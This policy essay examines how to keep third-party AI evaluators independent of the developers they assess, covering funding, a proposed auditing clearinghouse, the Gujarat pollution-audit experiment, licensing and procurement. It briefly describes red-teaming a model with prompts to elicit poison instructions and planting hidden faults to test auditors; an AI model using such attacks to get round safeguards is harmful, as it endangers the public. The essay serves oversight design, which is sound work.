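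Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, pointed out that the accord does not define who may do this work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She warned in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her objection is sound, although Schellman sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules. Several proposals go further and would stop companies from choosing or paying their own evaluators.

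### Who pays evaluators now

Private evaluators of advanced AI get most of their funding from philanthropy and payments from AI companies, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper estimates that non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full-time on this work. METR, one of the best-known non-profits, has 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. Many of the paper's authors work for such organisations, so they know the field first-hand but would also benefit from its growth.

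An evaluator that refuses developers' money still needs access to their models. It rarely gets more than a few weeks before a release, and confidential contracts determine what it may publish. If it publishes a harsh report, it may not be invited to test the next model. Developers often decline to rule out training on the evaluator's questions, so one round of testing can spoil a test that took months to write.

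Evaluators have tried to set their own terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed that September. Under these conditions, an evaluator should not belong to an AI developer, do other significant business with one or accept payment that depends on its findings. It should also keep full editorial control of its report. Scale AI would struggle to qualify because Meta owns a stake in it and it sells to other developers.

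These conditions still let the developer choose the evaluator and pay a fixed fee. A fixed fee removes the reward for a particular finding, but the evaluator may still hope to be hired again. The NTIA's *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, a US government report, quotes a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology that developers may avoid rigorous auditors in favor of superficial ones. If so, the strictest evaluators could have no clients even if they met every condition.

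### The clearinghouse

The day before the White House accord, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a different arrangement in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo. They note that people do not rely on car makers' own crash tests, but AI safety claims still come from developers or from assessors the developers choose.

Under one proposal, a new federal clearinghouse would oversee the firms that audit AI. It would accredit auditors that meet minimum standards. Developers that opt in would pay it fees, which would fund audits and help new auditing firms enter the market. When a developer needed an audit, the clearinghouse would assign it an accredited auditor.

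If the six companies that signed the accord each paid $5 million a year, the clearinghouse would have $30 million a year, three times CAISSI's annual budget. It could employ 120 specialists at $250,000 each, a large addition to a field of a few hundred. A company that disliked its auditor's report could not avoid the fee by hiring a more lenient auditor, and the clearinghouse would assign the auditor's next job.

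Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors to government testers partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less expert. That argument also counts against their plan, since the clearinghouse would be a federal body, as exposed to White House pressure as CAISSI is. Choosing auditors at random, under a published rule, would leave its officials much less room to favour anyone.

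A greater weakness is that developers may choose not to take part. A company that expects a bad report has a strong reason not to pay for one. The clearinghouse would then mostly audit careful companies, unless customers, insurers or governments refused to deal with unaudited ones. A legal duty to be audited would solve this. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits.

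Having a neutral body choose and pay the auditor also does not guarantee that anyone outside the company will read the audit report. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and publishing a summary or redacted version. A clearinghouse could make this a standard term of every audit.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence for the idea comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified private firm, which the plant hires and pays. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certificates for false reports. Yet before Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues began the experiment described in *Truth-telling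 by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told them that the reports were unreliable.

Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but visiting a typical textile plant three times and analysing the samples cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, makes a similar point about the White House accord, arguing that without rules, auditors who do the work properly will lose business to those who do not.

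With the state's pollution regulator, the researchers tested a new system on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
- **Central pay.** Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a common pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
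- **Repeat checks.** Engineering colleges measured the same pollutants again for a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- **A bonus for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

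Near the end, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. They found that 56% of readings met the legal limits, but auditors reported that 84% did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. For dust and soot, one of the air pollutants, auditors reported 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range.

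Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to roughly five. Fifteen firms worked under both systems in the second year and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors do not explain the drop.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and limiting the influence of their readings cuts it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

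This pattern makes sense because Gujarat's regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just over the limit. Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator was ready to act on them. The European AI Office could act on an honest AI audit in a similar way. But the White House accord creates no penalties, and the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board.

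### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers had too few plants to test random assignment, central pay and repeat checks separately, so they introduced them together and cannot say how much each contributed. The higher fee may also have mattered, because an auditor who earns more has more to lose if the regulator withdraws the auditor's certificate.

Pollution readings reported under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation as soon as the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomise the start of the bonus, so another change at the same time could have contributed to the jump.

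The parts probably depend on each other. If plants paid into a pool but still chose their auditors, they could keep choosing lenient ones. If auditors received a higher fee but nobody repeated their checks, they could keep inventing readings. A government that copied only the cheapest part, such as central pay, could not expect the same result.

The money for the pool in Gujarat came from research funds, so the experiment does not show whether companies would willingly pay fees. The law also required plants to be audited, whereas AI developers could choose whether to join the clearinghouse. Even with that requirement, about 30% of the plants submitted no audit report in a given year, although they risked closure. Some had changed their products or disputed that the rule covered them, but the researchers found signs that especially dirty plants were among those that did not submit reports.

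Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though they stress that both figures depend on strong assumptions. They followed the system for only two years, and auditors might in time learn to collude with the people who check them.

### Checking a judgement about an AI model

Repeat checks worked in Gujarat because two honest people who measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar numbers. A reading far below the repeat check was therefore good evidence that the auditor had been careless or dishonest. The law also fixed the limit on dust and soot in advance, at 150 milligrams per cubic metre of air.

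AI evaluators have no comparable instrument. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor intends. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, evaluators disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and often leave the criteria for passing unstated. Small differences in the model version or in how evaluators run the test can also change the results.

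Suppose an auditor tries 200 prompts to get a model to explain how to make a poison, and six succeed. If a second team runs the same prompts on the same version of the model and also counts about six successes, the first auditor counted honestly. But a rerun would not show whether the auditor had chosen easy prompts. To check that, the second team would have to devise its own attacks. If 40 of those succeeded, the first auditor may have been lenient, or the second team may have been more skilful or luckier.

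Paying AI auditors a bonus for agreeing with their checkers would be risky. In Gujarat, the way to agree with the repeat check was to report the truth, but an AI auditor could agree more easily by using familiar tests and avoiding unusual attacks that find new dangers.

A clearinghouse could also check auditors by planting known faults. It could have a developer prepare a model with, say, ten hidden faults, give the model to each auditor as if it were an ordinary job, and count how many the auditor reported. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work on a similar contract, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. Planting faults would make lazy and dishonest auditors easier to catch, though auditors would still learn mostly to find the kinds of faults that someone had thought to plant.

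Random assignment would also be harder for AI, because few groups can judge whether a model would help someone make a virus, while almost any certified firm could measure a textile plant's waste water. If three groups were qualified and two had recently worked for the developer, only one would be left to assign. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this takes a lot of time and effort. Longer assignments would suit AI, but they would also give the auditor and the company more time to grow close.

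### Federal research centres as assessors

Another proposal, Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2026), would avoid private firms altogether. It concerns the secret tests of AI models' hacking ability under Executive Order 14409. Liu objects that the director of the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

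Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These are non-profit or university laboratories that work for the government under long-term agreements. Liu names four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. The government would choose and pay the assessor, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do with cloud services under FedRAMP. Because the tests are classified, the public would learn little from them.

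The centres could start sooner than a clearinghouse because they already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money. Time may be the harder problem, because the order asks developers to give the government access for at most 30 days before the first outside partners receive the model. The centres would also depend heavily on the department whose judgement they would be checking. That is a milder conflict than depending on the developer, but a centre that embarrassed the department could lose work.

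A related proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would create a new centre of this kind at the Commerce Department to develop ways of measuring AI models. The centre could recruit staff more competitively than an ordinary government office. Better measurement methods would help everyone, including private auditors. But neither proposal would do much to build a private industry, and a national laboratory would compete with new firms for staff, as the British institute does.

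### Verifiers with and without a licence

Congress has also considered licensing private verifiers. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. According to *Who are independent verification organizations and what do they audit*, a blog post by the software company Airia, what appears to be the same draft would require large developers to be audited twice a year by licensed auditors that have no direct business relationship with them.

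A ban on business ties would exclude the most obviously conflicted firms. The ban would protect independence much better if someone other than the developer also chose the auditor, because a licensed firm with no other business from a developer could still want to be hired for next year's audit. The auditors would verify that developers meet their duties to be transparent, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but a developer could meet all of these duties and still release a dangerous model. Airia also complains that the draft does not specify what evidence would prove compliance, which would allow audits to become checklist exercises.

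The draft would also protect verifiers from civil lawsuits over their conclusions. This would encourage new firms to enter, since one lawsuit could ruin a company of 20 people, but it would give verifiers one less reason to be careful. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. A developer could point to a favourable audit after its model caused harm, and the victim would have no claim against the verifier who missed the fault.

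A draft bill from Anthropic, reported in October 2026, would not require evaluators to hold a licence. This is a reasonable position, because a licence might protect established firms and outdated tests, and without one small research groups could start work at once. The best objection, which Desai made to the accord, is that if anyone may call themselves an evaluator, a developer can meet its obligation with a weak one, and the public will have trouble telling weak evaluators from good ones. Leaving out the licence does not by itself settle who chooses the evaluator, who pays it or what it may publish.

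*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes accreditation and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the non-profit board that has overseen American financial auditors since 2002. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That would deter careless work better than a licence that nobody enforces. But American companies still hire and pay the financial auditors that the board oversees, and in every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

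### Voluntary standards and private funds

A company can already buy an AI assessment under a private standard. The accountants' association AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) have combined SOC 2, an accountant's examination of how a company protects data, with AIUC-1, a certificate that involves quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Because models change so quickly, quarterly tests are an improvement on a yearly report. But the company chooses and pays the assessor and can largely decide who sees the report. Desai admits that a stronger method alone cannot guarantee a credible result.

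Developers could fund evaluations without choosing the evaluators, and this would not require a new federal body. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes a common fund under independent management, which would pay assessors that have a proven record and good security. Independent management would also reduce the legal risk of competitors pooling their money. An earlier AI Safety Fund, run by the non-profit Meridian Institute, is a precedent. Such a fund could open quickly, but companies could stop contributing after a few unfavorable reports, so compulsory fees would be safer.

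Insurers could pay instead. An insurer that covers harm from AI loses money if an auditor overlooks a serious fault, so it has good reason to want an accurate report. It has less reason to publish the report, which helps it set prices better than its rivals. It may also ignore harms that nobody can sue over. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers insurers and regulators the most promising payers but recommends no particular model, because there is little evidence from outside Gujarat.

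### Public demand against developers' money

Public contracts are too small to replace what developers and philanthropists pay. At $250,000 per person, METR alone would cost $5 million to $12.5 million a year. One year of the AI Office's tender plus NIST's two known orders for AI tests would not cover the lower figure. The British institute has far more money but spends most of it on its own work.

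More money would also not give evaluators access to unreleased models. Governments can better secure that access by using their leverage as large customers for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends making audits a condition of public purchases, with stricter requirements for uses such as health and defence. An agency could go further and buy only models whose developers give access to an auditor assigned by a neutral body. Joining the clearinghouse would remain legally voluntary, but a company that stayed out would lose those sales.

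A charge on the same purchases could fund the audits. If federal agencies spent $500 million a year on AI models, a 1% charge would raise $5 million. Developers might pass the charge on to the government through higher prices, but that would matter little because the purpose is to control who receives the money. This arrangement would work best on developers that want federal contracts and worst on those that sell mostly to consumers. It could also burden small suppliers, so the size of the audit would have to match the risk.

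Takeovers are harder to offset. A steady public contract helps an evaluation firm stay independent, but it also makes the firm more attractive to buyers, and no testing contract in the cases so far is worth nearly as much as Meta paid for its share of Scale AI. A security company would be a less worrying owner than an AI developer because it does not make the models being tested, but it might still sell other services to developers or turn a public testing group into a private product team.

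A government cannot easily outbid a developer that wants to buy an evaluator, but it can make the purchase less damaging. Its contracts could specify that if a developer takes a large stake in the evaluator, the contract ends and the government receives the test questions, scoring rules and past results. A clearinghouse could also suspend the evaluator's accreditation to test models from its new owner or the owner's rivals. The staff could still leave for the developer, and they would be the hardest part to replace in a field of a few hundred people.
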